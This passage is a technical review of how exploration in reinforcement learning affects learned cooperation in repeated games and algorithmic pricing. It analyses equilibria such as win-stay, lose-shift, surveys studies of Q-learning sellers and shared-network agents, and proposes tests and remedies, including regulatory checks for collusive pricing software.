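Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026), in *Learning to Charge More*, prove that both kinds of outcome are possible. In their model, sellers explore for a limited time using the Boltzmann rule, then always charge the price with the highest Q-value. Chica and colleagues give conditions on the Q-values when exploration ends under which the sellers keep charging a high price forever. They also prove that learning reaches these conditions with positive probability, even if every Q-value starts at zero.

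In the running example, if two agents with all-zero tables both cooperate in every exploratory round, the value of cooperating after mutual cooperation rises above zero. The value of defecting there stays at zero because neither agent has tried it, so they cooperate forever once exploration ends. But if they choose uniformly at random, the chance of this is about one in a million over ten exploratory rounds, and effectively zero over the 250,000 random choices in the main pricing experiment. The proof shows that prices can lock in this way, but not that the simulated sellers' prices did. The competitive price can also lock in by the same argument.

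Chica and colleagues identify three kinds of strategy that can support the high price:

- Naive collusion does not punish price cuts. It is not an equilibrium unless the high price would already be one in a single round.
- Grim trigger is an equilibrium if the sellers are patient enough.
- Increasing-price strategies also involve punishment and reward, and resemble what simulations have found.

A high price at the end of training is compatible with all three, so an auditor who sees only that price can't tell whether the sellers would respond to a price cut, or whether the high price would last if exploration resumed.

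### Would real sellers stop exploring?

Learning on this schedule is slow. Bichler and colleagues mention a report that the average product price on Amazon changed every ten minutes by 2018. At that pace, the 850,000 rounds in the faster example above would take 16 years. Calvano and colleagues suggest that firms would train their software in simulations before using it. They could then explore early on without losing profit, but sellers trained with one rival coordinate poorly with another at first. Meylahn and Schäfer argue that firms in changing markets may not want to stop exploring at all.

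Bichler and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations in which margins in local markets with two stations rose by 28% when both adopted pricing software. Calvano and colleagues point out that such studies typically can't identify the mechanism behind the higher prices. Bichler and colleagues see little evidence that Q-learning is widely used for pricing, so these exploration schedules may not describe what firms run.

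If firms do use Q-learning, each can choose its own settings. Calvano and colleagues treated α and β as given, but suggested studying a game in which firms choose them strategically. Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025) simulated such a game in *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*. Sellers chose among seven prices, and the one with the lower price served the whole market. Each seller could choose from 1,000 combinations of α, ε and δ. The researchers simulated every pairing 40 times for 40,000 rounds and averaged profit over all rounds, so the average included any profit lost while exploring.

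In the one equilibrium found, both sellers choose α = 0.12, ε = 0.278 and δ = 0.22, and prices are noisy and only slightly above the competitive level. The sellers care equally about profits in every round, but they choose a low δ because an impatient algorithm earns more against the rival's algorithm. An algorithm's δ therefore need not match its owner's patience.

This δ is also too low for ordinary grim-trigger collusion. In this market, the threat of a permanent return to the competitive price of 1 can sustain a price of 2 only if δ is above 0.4, and the monopoly price of 3 only if it is above 0.64. Carissimo and colleagues conclude that designers must coordinate their settings to get the highly collusive results in earlier work, and they regard such coordination as explicit collusion.

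Exploration costs sellers nothing if only the profits from their final, fixed strategies count. When Carissimo and colleagues counted profits this way, the equilibrium changed, and the sellers chose δ = 0.99 and ε = 0.44. So a firm that can train its software cheaply in advance may have its own reasons to choose a high discount factor and heavy exploration, although Carissimo and colleagues argue that firms would have to coordinate to train together in this way.

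They also conclude that no seller would choose a decaying ε if exploration is costly. Their simulations don't test this, because all 1,000 combinations keep ε constant. A seller that explored early and then stopped might earn more than one that kept choosing random prices in 28% of rounds.

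## Neural networks, many agents and other ways of exploring

The results so far mostly concern two agents that store their Q-values in tables and explore by the ε-greedy rule. Adding agents makes accidents more frequent. If n agents each tremble independently with probability e, nobody trembles with probability (1 − e)^n, so the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − e)^n

At ε = 0.1 (e = 0.05), this is about 10% for two agents and 40% for ten.

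The damage depends on how the group reacts. Take a group version of win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS), in which everyone cooperates after a round in which all made the same move and defects otherwise. To keep the payoffs of the running example, let each cooperator give up 0.2 and create a benefit of 0.8, now split equally among the others. One tremble then costs the whole group two rounds of full cooperation, as it does a pair. An agent's cooperation also has less influence on the next round, because it produces a match only if none of the other n − 1 agents trembles. The Q-value gap after a matching round becomes

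−0.2 + δ[(1 − e)^(n−1) − e^(n−1)](0.6 − 0.8ε)

With n = 2 this is the earlier formula. At δ = 0.8 and ε = 0.1 it gives:

| Agents | At least one trembles | Everyone cooperates, if all keep the strategy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 82% of rounds | 0.17 |
| 5 | 23% | 60% | 0.14 |
| 10 | 40% | 36% | 0.06 |
| 20 | 64% | 13% | −0.04 |

The strategy stops being an equilibrium at 16 agents. With 20 agents, no discount factor below 1 would make the gap positive, so the agents would have to explore less. Ten agents would need an exploration rate ε of about 0.02 to cooperate as often as two agents do at 0.1.

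Q-tables also become impractical as groups grow. A memory-one agent in a group of ten has to distinguish 1,024 outcomes and store 2,048 Q-values, compared with eight for an agent in a pair.

### Smaller groups inside large populations

In a large population, an agent usually deals with only a few others at a time, so the size of these groups matters more than the size of the population. Geng and colleagues derive a limit on group size for a public goods game. Each of k members can contribute to a pool, which the game multiplies by r_A in a prosperous environment or by a smaller r_B in a degraded one and divides equally. Each defector adds 1/k to the risk of degradation, and the environment recovers only when everyone contributes. When exploration is rare and δ(r_A − r_B) is at least 1, contributing in both environments is an equilibrium if

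k < r_A + δ(r_A − r_B)

With the simulated multipliers, 2.8 and 1.2, the limit on group size is 4.4 for very patient agents. A group of three can sustain cooperation at δ = 0.65, a group of four needs δ above 0.75, and a group of five can't sustain it at any δ. Patience helps only a little because each member's influence on the environment shrinks as the group grows.

Agents who rarely meet the same partner twice can't punish defectors directly, but they can rely on reputations. Geng and colleagues consider agents who refuse to help anyone with a bad reputation. If defectors get a bad reputation and an agent sees its partner's reputation with probability q, helping partners with a good reputation is stable when δq > c/b. In the running example with q = 0.9, δ must exceed 0.28.

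The number of partners also changes how noisy learning is. Geng and colleagues simulated groups of three and found that agents that belonged to fewer groups reached cooperation sooner. They attribute this to smaller samples between updates, which increase the sampling noise that Barfuss and Meylahn credited with promoting cooperation between two agents.

### Other agents' exploration without any temptation

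More agents can cause trouble even when nobody gains by defecting. *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games* (Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, 2012) studies agents that all receive the same reward but can't see each other's actions. It defines "global exploration" as the probability that at least one of n agents explores, 1 − (1 − ε)^n. For ten agents at ε = 0.1, this is 65%, which includes random picks that happen to match the preferred action. With two actions, the chance of a tremble, meaning that at least one agent departs from its preferred action, is 40%.

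In the alter-exploration problem, an agent that gets a poor reward after another agent's random move may wrongly conclude that its own action was bad. If it changes its policy, the other agents face a real change and may adapt in turn.

In a two-agent game with three actions, exploration can make the action needed for the best joint result look like the worst one. The agents get 11 if both choose the first action, but −30 if one chooses the first and the other the second. Against an exploring partner who picks at random, the first action earns −6.33 on average and the third earns 1.67. Plain Q-learners ended up with the best joint action in only 16% of trials.

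Matignon and colleagues then increased the number of agents in a game with a similar penalty for poor coordination:

| Agents | Success with fixed rewards | Success when one reward varied at random |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 100% | 98% |
| 4 | 100% | 6% |
| 5 | 100% | 10% |

Here success means that the agents' preferred actions formed the best joint action at the end of training. The collapse occurred only with both more agents and random rewards, which fits Matignon and colleagues' explanation that agents struggle to tell one source of noise from the other. The results don't isolate the effect of group size, though, because the researchers tuned the settings by trial and error and lengthened training from 10,000 to 80,000 rounds as the group grew.

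Gradually reducing exploration didn't reliably solve the problem. In a two-agent game with a large penalty, the amount of randomness was multiplied by a fixed factor after each of 3,000 rounds. The success rate was 0% with a factor of 0.9, 97% with 0.997 and 73% with 0.998. At 0.9, exploration ended before the agents had learned enough, while at 0.998 they were still choosing almost at random when training stopped.

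For their larger tests, they held global exploration at about 10% instead. This keeps the noise down, but with 270 agents, each explores only about once in 2,600 steps and so learns slowly about its alternatives. *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) extends the problem to tasks that take many steps, where a random move can spoil a short sequence of actions or send all the agents down a different path for the rest of the episode.

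### When mistakes depend on their cost

An ε-greedy agent makes a ruinous mistake as often as a trivial one. Under Boltzmann exploration, also called softmax, costly mistakes are rarer. With two actions whose Q-values differ by a gap G, it takes the worse one with probability

1 / (1 + exp(G/τ))

where τ, the temperature, sets how random the choice is. A temperature has the same units as the payoffs, so a value from one paper means little in a game with larger or smaller rewards.

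This does not necessarily make cooperation safer. For example, when two WSLS agents at δ = 0.8 have values that assume no exploration, defecting after mutual cooperation lowers the defector's own discounted payoff by only 0.28 but its partner's by 1.28. Softmax takes only the defector's own loss into account, so the mistake that most disrupts cooperation is fairly common. Failing to punish after a mismatch would lower the agent's own discounted payoff by 0.68, so it almost never happens.

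Accidental defections also shrink the Q-value gap, which makes softmax agents defect by accident even more often. To find where this feedback stops, one can solve for mistake rates and Q-values that are consistent with each other. Economists call such a solution a quantal-response equilibrium. According to the literature review in *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA*, softmax Q-learners converge to these equilibria in important classes of games.

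For the running example, with Q-learning's update rule, the calculation gives the following:

| Temperature τ | Accidental defections after a matching round | Gap after a matching round |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.4% | 0.27 |
| 0.06 | 1.5% | 0.25 |
| above 0.065 | no WSLS equilibrium | – |

A pair of softmax learners can look very reliable just below the temperature at which its cooperation ends. At that temperature, the agents defect by accident in only 3.7% of the rounds in which they mean to cooperate. Above it, each increase in mistakes causes a larger one until WSLS is gone. Under ε-greedy exploration, WSLS remains an equilibrium until the tremble probability reaches 15%, because that probability doesn't rise as the gap between the actions' Q-values shrinks.

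The temperature limit for cooperation rises with the discount factor δ, from about 0.02 at δ = 0.5 to 0.094 at δ = 0.99. A designer who lowers δ but leaves the exploration temperature unchanged could therefore lose cooperation.

### One neural network for 900 agents

Weng and Lee (2026), in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a deep Q-network, which estimates Q-values with a neural network instead of looking them up in a table. They had 900 agents use the same network, and cooperation fell steadily as the agents explored more. Deep Q-learners can still cooperate, as Bertrand and colleagues found in self-play.

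The agents occupied a 30 × 30 grid whose opposite edges joined. In each round, every agent played the same move against all four neighbours and received the average payoff. The payoffs were R = 1, P = 0, T = 1 + d and S = −d, with d between 0.10 and 0.40. Each agent saw only its own last move and those of its neighbours. The network learned from the pooled experience of all agents, with δ = 0.99.

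The agents explored using the softmax rule, with a temperature that fell linearly over 95,000 training steps. Weng and Lee summarise each schedule by B, the average temperature in the first half of training. After training, they switched learning off, set the temperature to 0.10 in every case, and measured cooperation over 5,000 steps, averaging over 30 runs.

At d = 0.25, cooperation stayed relatively high up to about B = 0.2 and then declined. In harsher dilemmas, less exploration was enough to make cooperation decline. The decline was similar with 1,600 and 2,500 agents. Changing δ affected the level of cooperation under weak exploration but didn't prevent the collapse under strong exploration. Changing the network's size or the training method didn't prevent it either.

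Weng and Lee conclude that the cause is the shared network and not noise alone. On their account, agents in different situations and at different stages of learning pull the same parameters in conflicting directions, until the network can no longer separate cooperation from defection. They offer several pieces of evidence:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Split the agents at random into ten groups, each with its own network | The harshest dilemma that met the cooperation criterion first fell with B, then levelled off and partly recovered |
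| Tell the network the current temperature | Some improvement at low B, worse than before at high B |
| Tell it roughly how far training has progressed | A large improvement, but only in a narrow middle range of B |
| Tell it both | Cooperation stable, and slightly higher as B rises |
| Compare the Q-values of the two moves | The average gap shrinks towards zero as B rises |

The test with ten networks is weaker than it looks. Weng and Lee counted the single network as cooperative above 55% cooperation, but lowered the threshold to 15% for the ten networks because these cooperated much less to begin with. Reducing the sharing therefore changed the shape of the decline but also lowered the overall level of cooperation, which is hard to reconcile with sharing being the main obstacle. In Bertrand and colleagues' proofs, sharing a table even helps, because both agents switch to cooperation in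 the same round.

The network also has enough capacity. Five yes-or-no inputs allow only 32 situations, so there are 64 Q-values to learn, two for each situation, and a network with 96 hidden units can store them all. Updates for one situation could still disturb the values for another during training. Comparing the network with a shared table, which pools the agents' experience but keeps the situations separate, would test for this. A further comparison with 900 separate learners would show how much of the collapse occurs without any sharing.

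The extra inputs are the best evidence for part of the explanation. Four cooperating neighbours can mean something different early in training, when they may be acting at random, than later. But the temperature falls linearly within a run, so it already indicates how far training has progressed. If missing information were the whole problem, adding the second signal should have made little difference. Perhaps the network learns more easily from the two together.

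Weng and Lee also argue that incentives can't be responsible, because cooperation collapses even when the payoffs stay the same. However, exploration changes which move earns more. At d = 0.25, their payoffs are the same as in Barfuss and Meylahn's game with T = 1.25. For two softmax agents in that game, the calculation above puts the end of WSLS near τ = 0.19 at δ = 0.99, close to where cooperation began to fall in Weng and Lee's study. The match may be a coincidence, since B is an average over a changing temperature and their agents have four neighbours. But the calculation shows that noise of this size can destroy cooperation without a shared network.

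Their measurements establish that the damage happens during training, since every trained network was tested at the same temperature afterwards. A further test was meant to remove randomness from the agents' choices, but it set the temperature to 1, which by their own formula makes choices more random than 0.10 does, so it can't show how the agents would behave without noise. The gap between Q-values shrank, but wherever cooperation was far below 50%, the network must still have given defection the higher Q-value, because equal Q-values would produce 50% cooperation under softmax.

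The effect of the neighbour network is also unclear. According to the abstract, random networks eliminate cooperation, but in the results, random networks in which everyone has four neighbours behave almost exactly like the grid. Only small-world networks, which add some long-distance links, have little cooperation at any B. Weng and Lee attribute the low cooperation to rapid mixing across the population, but random networks also mix rapidly.

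### How exploration can remove defection

In *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*, more exploration has the opposite effect, up to a point. The learners are actor–critic agents, which store their probabilities of acting separately from their value estimates. They use entropy regularisation, a bonus for keeping their choices random, whose weight is η. If z is the logarithm of the odds that an agent cooperates, and G is now the value of cooperating minus that of defecting, z changes at the rate

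G − ηz

The first term raises the odds of whichever action is worth more. The second pulls the odds back towards even, so an old advantage fades in a time of about 1/η unless new experience renews it. The agent settles at z = G/η, which is the softmax rule with temperature η.

The game has two environments. In the prosperous one, a player who cooperates loses 1 and the other player gains 5. Any defection moves both players to a degraded environment, where they earn nothing whatever they do and have a 0.05 probability of returning each round. The agents see the environment but not each other's last move. Cooperation can last because a defection leaves both players earning nothing for 20 rounds on average.

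The paper shows learning paths at δ = 0.9 for four values of η. Solving its equations for two agents with equal probabilities gives the outcomes at which learning can settle:

| η | Probability of cooperating in the prosperous environment |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13% or nearly 100%, depending on the start |
| 1.5 | nearly 100% |
| 3 | 52% or nearly 100%, depending on the start |
| 5.5 | 51% |

The defecting outcome disappears because it depends on cooperation being rare. An agent can't save the environment by cooperating if the other player is about to defect. At δ = 0.9, cooperating becomes the better choice once the other player cooperates more than 48% of the time. Exploration pulls two defectors' cooperation rates towards 50%. As they cooperate more often, defection loses some of its advantage, so they cooperate still more. When η is above about 0.89, this continues until they reach the cooperative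 outcome. At very high η, the pull towards 50% also outweighs the advantage of cooperating.

δ decides whether this can work. With these payoffs, the break-even point drops below 50% only when δ exceeds 0.83. At δ = 0.5 it is 64%, so two agents choosing completely at random would still do better by defecting, and some outcome with more defection than cooperation survives at every η.

The exploration rule matters as much. If the agents in this game used ε-greedy exploration and still valued the future in the same way, a defecting pair would cooperate by accident with probability ε/2, however small the advantage of defecting became. Defection would then remain an equilibrium until ε reached about 0.96. Entropy regularisation is effective here because of the feedback between mistakes and values, which speeds up the loss of whichever behaviour has the weaker incentive. The same feedback makes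 WSLS fragile under softmax in the ordinary repeated game.

### Why the two conclusions are compatible

Exploration helps agents leave a bad outcome but also disrupts a good one, so its effect depends partly on where they start. *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (2019) reports both effects in the same population of agents. With more exploration, the population moved faster through the stages that led to cooperation but was less cooperative at the end. With too little exploration, it never reached cooperation, even in twice as many episodes.

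The exploration rate at which cooperation stops being an equilibrium also depends on how defection is punished. WSLS agents punish each other, even for accidental defections. Geng and colleagues also analyse a game in which defection worsens the environment and mutual cooperation restores it at once. Unconditional cooperation can be an equilibrium in this game, but never in the ordinary repeated game. With a cost of 1, benefits of 5 and 2 in the two environments and δ = 0.999, their formulas show that it remains an equilibrium up to an ε of about 0.84. For WSLS in an ordinary repeated game with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 5, the limit is about 0.44.

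Larger games show the same dependence on the amount of exploration. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes an analysis of a public goods game in which far-sighted players who explored little were the most likely to return cooperation. In *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation* (2026), cooperation in a population with reputations rose slightly as the baseline exploration rate increased from very low values, then dropped sharply, then climbed back towards 50%. The first rise came from agents correcting early misjudgments, and the second came from agents choosing at random rather than learning to cooperate. Comparing only the middle and top of that range would therefore give the false impression that exploration promotes cooperation.

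## Testing and repairing learned cooperation

If two trained memory-one agents are cooperating, five tests can detect most of the ways that cooperation could later fail. The tests are listed from least to most effort. The numbers below use the running example with δ = 0.8, ε = 0.1 and α = 0.1 unless otherwise stated.

### Reading the table and forcing a defection

The first test needs no simulation. It lists each agent's preferred action after each of the four possible outcomes of a round, then traces play from each outcome, assuming neither agent deviates from those actions. Two win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) agents return to mutual cooperation (CC) within two rounds from any outcome. Two grim-trigger (GT) agents stay in CC if they start there, and otherwise end up in mutual defection (DD).

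The Q-values are also informative. In a WSLS pair, the value of cooperating after CC should exceed the value of defecting by about 0.17. But entries that the agents rarely update may be unreliable. If ε decayed to zero during training, the value of defecting after CC may date from when the partner was still choosing at random, so a large gap is weak evidence.

The second test turns off learning and exploration, starts from CC, and makes one agent defect once to see whether CC returns and whether the defector gained. In a WSLS pair, the defector should lose 0.28. Two unconditional cooperators return to CC even sooner, but the defector keeps its gain of 0.2, so they have a reason to change once learning resumes. The test needs a second run with the other agent defecting, because the two may hold different strategies.

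Learning has to be off during the test because two memoryless agents that are still learning can play DC, DD, CC, the same sequence a WSLS pair plays after a slip. With their values frozen, the memoryless agents go straight from DC to CC. For a four-state table, forcing a defection only confirms what the table already implies, though it can expose a programming error such as a swapped state order. For a large table or a neural network, it may be the only practical way to see a punishment. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) applies the test to pricing agents and averages the response over 80 training runs. Averaging reduces chance variation but can also hide pairs that never recover, so the individual runs are worth checking too.

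### Running the agents as they will be used

The next step is to turn learning back on, with the α and ε the agents will have in use, and record both outcomes and strategies. Experiments that let exploration fade before measuring do not include this test.

With constant rates, the agents will eventually leave any strategy pair, so the run has to be long enough to include many departures and returns. If two agents split their time equally between two strategies, and their stays have random (exponentially distributed) lengths, the standard error of the measured share is about 50/√N percentage points after N switches. The error is 25 points after four switches and 5 points after 100. A run without any switch gives only a lower bound on the average stay. After a million rounds without a departure, one can be 95% confident that the average stay exceeds about 330,000 rounds.

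The fourth test repeats this run from several starting Q-tables, including at least the all-defect (AD) values and the WSLS values. Starting from AD tests whether the agents can learn to cooperate, and starting from WSLS tests whether they can keep cooperating. If these two runs end with different occupation times, the result still depends on the starting Q-table, and averaging the runs would hide that.

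Similar occupation times across runs are not conclusive either. Meylahn and Schäfer show a case in which ten runs seem to approach the same shares of time in each strategy pair after 200 million rounds, while the agents still spend long periods in one pair before switching. They warn that the measured shares may be misleading in such cases. Counting the switches helps to identify these cases.

### Partners from other training runs

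The last test pairs agents that did not train together. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, ran it on Q-learning sellers in the market that Calvano and colleagues used, with 20 prices and production costs between 1 and 1.7. After training, the collusion index was between 0.70 and 0.87, and the sellers punished forced price cuts. The researchers then matched sellers from different runs, with learning and exploration off:

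| Partner | Learning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| From the same run | Off | Index of 0.70 to 0.87 |
| From another run, same costs | Off | Index near 0, however long they played |
| From another run, different costs | Off | Index 72% lower than in training, on average |
| From another run | On, without exploration | Index high again, but only after a very long time |

The third row looks better than the second mainly because the lower-cost seller often did well, not because the two sellers were colluding.

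Eschenbaum and colleagues attribute the breakdown to overfitting: each seller had learned to cooperate with one particular rival. They mapped where play would go from every possible pair of prices. Two pairs of sellers had settled on the same high price, but one pair returned to it from every starting point and the other from only some. When they matched a seller from one pair with a seller from the other, play could settle in several places, none of them the high price.

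With 20 prices there are 400 states, which allow a huge number of incompatible punishments. Memory-one agents in the prisoner's dilemma have only four states, and win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) is their only equilibrium that sustains cooperation despite trembles. Two agents that learned WSLS in separate runs will therefore cooperate within two rounds. The danger is that the runs ended with different strategies. At ε = 0.1, a WSLS agent paired with an always-defect (AD) agent averages 0.14 per round, while the AD agent averages 0.59. Two AD agents would average 0.23 each.

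Eschenbaum and colleagues also found a way to keep prices high after a change of partner. They let each seller see only its own last price, which reduced the number of states to 20. Prices were then high only in the markets with higher costs, but the index was virtually the same with a new partner as in training. They call this robust collusion, but the term overstates the result. A seller that can't see its rival's price can't punish a price cut, so punishment can't be keeping these prices up. More likely, the sellers are overlooking profitable cuts. Consistent with this, the index was lower when the sellers continued to learn.

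### Diagnosis from a log of outcomes

Often the only evidence is a record of play. If the strategies stay fixed and ε = 0.1, the Markov calculation used earlier for single slips gives these long-run shares:

| CC | One defects | DD | Strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9.5% | 0.25% | Both always cooperate |
| 82% | 9.5% | 9% | Both WSLS |
| 43% | 9.5% | 47.5% | Both lose-shift |
| 25% | 50% | 25% | Both tit-for-tat |
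| 20% | 41% | 39% | WSLS with GT |
| 2.5% | 50% | 47.5% | WSLS with AD |
| 2.5% | 9.5% | 88% | Both GT |
| 0.25% | 9.5% | 90% | Both AD |

The second column is the quickest clue. Two agents that always intend the same move play different moves in only 9.5% of rounds at this ε, so a larger share means that they often intend different moves. If the same agent is nearly always exploited, the pair probably holds two different strategies. In the two mixed rows, for example, the WSLS agent is exploited in more than 90% of the rounds where the moves differ.

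About 82% mutual cooperation points to WSLS. A figure of 90% may look better, but it suggests agents that don't punish.

If CC, CD, DC and DD each make up 25% of rounds, the agents may be copying each other's last move, as in tit-for-tat, repeating their own last move, or choosing at random. The order of the rounds shows which, because CD is usually followed by DC under copying and by another CD under repetition, while random play has no pattern. Two Q-learners can't settle on tit-for-tat, so equal shares over a long run with learning on are a reason to check for a bug.

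Grim trigger (GT) and always defect (AD) both produce mutual defection in about 90% of rounds, so a short log can't reliably tell them apart. The Q-table can be used to distinguish them, because after mutual cooperation (CC) a GT agent values cooperation above defection and an AD agent doesn't. Without the table, one would need a log long enough to contain a fair number of CC rounds, and then check what the agent did after them.

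A single cooperation rate is much less informative than the full log. If a report gives 42% mutual cooperation, the agents could be using lose-shift (43%), each pair could be spending half its time in WSLS and half in AD (41%), or half of the pairs could be using WSLS permanently and the rest AD (41%). The other two columns barely differ between these cases either. In the log, lose-shift agents can be recognized because they usually defect right after CC, and following individual pairs shows whether each one switches between WSLS and AD or stays with one of them.

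### What each remedy buys

The next table shows the effect of changing one setting at a time. The third column gives how many accidental defections in quick succession it would take for an agent, starting from its average Q-values, to prefer defecting to cooperating.

| Change | Smallest gap | Defections to reverse it | CC while the strategy lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.17 | 2 | 82% |
| ε from 0.1 to 0.05 | 0.23 | 2 | 90% |
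| α from 0.1 to 0.05 | 0.17 | 4 | 82% |
| δ from 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.22 | 2 | 82% |
| Learner counts its own exploration | 0.19 | 2 | 82% |
| Two rounds of memory | 0.46 | 4 | 74% |

**Lowering ε** is usually the first thing to try because it widens the gap and makes accidents rarer. At ε = 0.05, the WSLS gap exceeds the AD gap of 0.20, so Meylahn and Schäfer's rule predicts mostly cooperation. But lowering ε also slows discovery, and a pair that is defecting when ε falls may keep defecting for a very long time. It is therefore safer to lower ε after the agents have learned to cooperate.

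Halving α leaves the gap unchanged and halves the damage from each accident, but learning and repairing any damage both take about twice as long. In Schaefer's simulations, a smaller α made cooperation possible in a wider range of games. Xu and Zhao, however, saw less cooperation at a lower α in memoryless agents.

Raising δ makes future punishment count for more, and in the pricing experiments patient sellers colluded far more than impatient ones. But repair takes twice as long at δ = 0.9 as at 0.8, and the gap cannot grow much further. Changing δ may also not be an option if it represents how much the owner actually values later rewards.

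Switching from Q-learning to Expected SARSA, which accounts for the learner's own exploration, takes almost no effort but adds only 0.014 to the gap. Barfuss and Meylahn got high cooperation with this rule, but their agents also learned in batches and had δ = 0.99, so their result doesn't isolate the rule's effect.

**Longer memory.** Ueda's *Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium in repeated prisoners' dilemma* studies all-or-none, the strategy with a two-round punishment. It cooperates only if the players' moves matched in both of the last two rounds. Without exploration, all-or-none is an equilibrium in the running example when δ exceeds 0.26, compared with 0.33 for WSLS, and it can also sustain cooperation with the textbook payoffs, where WSLS cannot.

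The longer punishment explains both the wide gap in the table and the lower share of mutual cooperation. More memory isn't always better. Ueda also analyses a delayed version of WSLS that reacts to the outcome two rounds ago instead of the last one, and it needs a δ above 0.58. WSLS remains an equilibrium when the agents can remember more. However, these results come from proofs about equilibria, not simulations of learning. A memory-two agent has 32 Q-values to learn and might not find all-or-none in a reasonable time.

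### Learning in phases

Two agents that learn continuously keep changing each other's environment. Arslan and Yüksel (2015), in *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games*, avoid this by dividing play into phases:

1. Each agent keeps one policy for the whole phase, apart from occasional random moves, and updates its Q-values in the background.
2. At the end of the phase, it checks whether the policy is still a best reply according to those values, within a small tolerance.
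3. If so, it keeps the policy. If not, it switches to a best reply with some probability and otherwise waits for another phase.

A run of accidental defections therefore can't change an agent's behaviour during a phase, and a long phase averages it out. The random waiting in the third step sometimes lets only one agent switch. Without this wait, both agents could keep responding to strategies that the other was just abandoning.

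Arslan and Yüksel prove that play will be at an equilibrium with probability as close to 1 as desired if the phases are long enough and both the tolerance and the exploration rate are small enough. The result applies to games in which agents can reach an equilibrium from any combination of policies by switching to best replies one agent at a time.

They tested the method in a prisoner's dilemma with T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −1. The agents saw only a signal of whether both had cooperated in the last round, and it was wrong 30% of the time. The agents went through 1,000 policy updates, starting from all 16 pairs of policies.

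| Rounds per phase | Share of updates at an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 25 | 53% |
| 50 | 78% |
| 100 | 93% |
| 1,000 | 99% |

This is strong evidence for long phases, but not for cooperation. Arslan and Yüksel say that the game has a cooperative equilibrium if δ is high enough and the signal is accurate enough. With a 30% error rate, the signal is too inaccurate at any δ. Cooperating costs an agent 1 and raises the chance of a good signal from 30% to 70%. If both agents cooperate only after good signals, a good signal is worth 1/(1 − 0.4δ) more than a bad one, which is less than 1.67. The benefit of cooperating is therefore below 0.4 × 1.67 = 0.67, less than its cost. Always defecting is the best reply to every policy in this game, so the 99% must be mutual defection. Even very patient agents would need an error rate below 25% to sustain cooperation.

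Barfuss and Meylahn's batch learners are better evidence that phases can help cooperation. They also kept their strategies fixed between updates, and they reached WSLS in more than 80% of runs. But the agents must start and end phases together, and they react to a real change only at the end of a phase. Phases also have to be long, several thousand rounds at ε = 0.1, to cover actions that the agents rarely take.

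### Forgiving a partner's accidents

Another approach gives less weight to bad results, because a partner's random move may have caused them. Hysteretic learning uses two learning rates, one for raising a value and a smaller one for lowering it. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat set these to 0.1 and 0.01 in *Hysteretic Q-Learning* and tested the method in two games with shared rewards and heavy penalties for poor coordination. In 3,000 trials of each game, hysteretic learners ended with the best joint action more than 99% of the time, compared with 12% and 64% for ordinary Q-learners. Agents that ignored bad results did so 96% of the time in one game but only 51% in the other, which had two equally good solutions, so the agents could each aim for a different one.

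Hysteretic learning protects cooperation by slowing the damage from accidental defections. For agents in the running example that learned without exploration, a lowering rate of 0.01 raises the number of quick accidental defections needed to reverse the preference after CC from 3 to 25. It doesn't make defection less attractive on average. With ε = 0.1 and both rates in use, the average gap is about 0.15, slightly less than the ordinary 0.17. Good surprises now count ten times as much as bad ones, including the partner's accidental cooperation during a punishment round, so the agent underestimates how much it loses by being punished.

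Lenient learning makes the forgiveness temporary. In the version that *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes, each action in each state has its own leniency temperature, and the agent ignores a downward correction with probability

1 − exp(−K × temperature)

where K is a constant. The temperature falls by a fixed factor after each update. If K times the temperature starts at 3 and falls by 1% each time, the agent at first ignores 95% of bad results, but only 10% after about 340 updates. Wei and Luke (2016), in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, compared a lenient algorithm with several others and found it in the top rank more often than any rival.

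Leniency fades fastest where an agent has the most experience. According to *Lenient Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), this fading helps agents avoid poor joint policies when rewards are random. Hysteretic learners never lose their bias, and *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* notes that misleading random rewards can still draw them towards poor policies. Under constant exploration, however, leniency is better suited to helping agents find cooperation than to helping them keep it. Two cooperating agents update the value of cooperating after CC in most rounds, so that value loses its protection first, while the agents still defect by accident.

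All these tests used shared rewards, so no agent could gain by exploiting a partner's forgiveness, as it can in a prisoner's dilemma. With a lowering rate of 0.01, the exploited memoryless agent in the earlier example would keep cooperating for 693 rounds instead of 69. A designer who controls both agents may accept that risk, but an agent that will meet unfamiliar agents should probably be less forgiving.

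### When cooperation is unwanted

Reversing these changes in pricing software, with more exploration, faster learning and a lower δ, makes high prices harder to sustain. In the running example, AD should dominate once ε is above 0.075, although WSLS remains an equilibrium until ε is much higher. But exploration is a crude way to protect customers, because random prices cost the sellers money and are sometimes high.

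Carissimo and colleagues mention a proposal by some legal scholars to ban algorithms that base their prices on rivals' past prices. They doubt that a ban would be realistic or would help consumers much. The own-price sellers studied by Eschenbaum and colleagues would comply with such a ban, yet some of them charged high prices and continued to do so with new partners. A regulator would also have to make sure that the software explored enough to discover profitable price cuts.

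The partner test could help here too. Eschenbaum and colleagues found that sellers with full memory priced competitively when they first met if they had trained separately. So if two firms' programs charge high prices from the start, there is reason to ask whether the firms coordinated the design or trained the programs together. High prices that appear only after months of learning in the market would not point to coordination in the same way.

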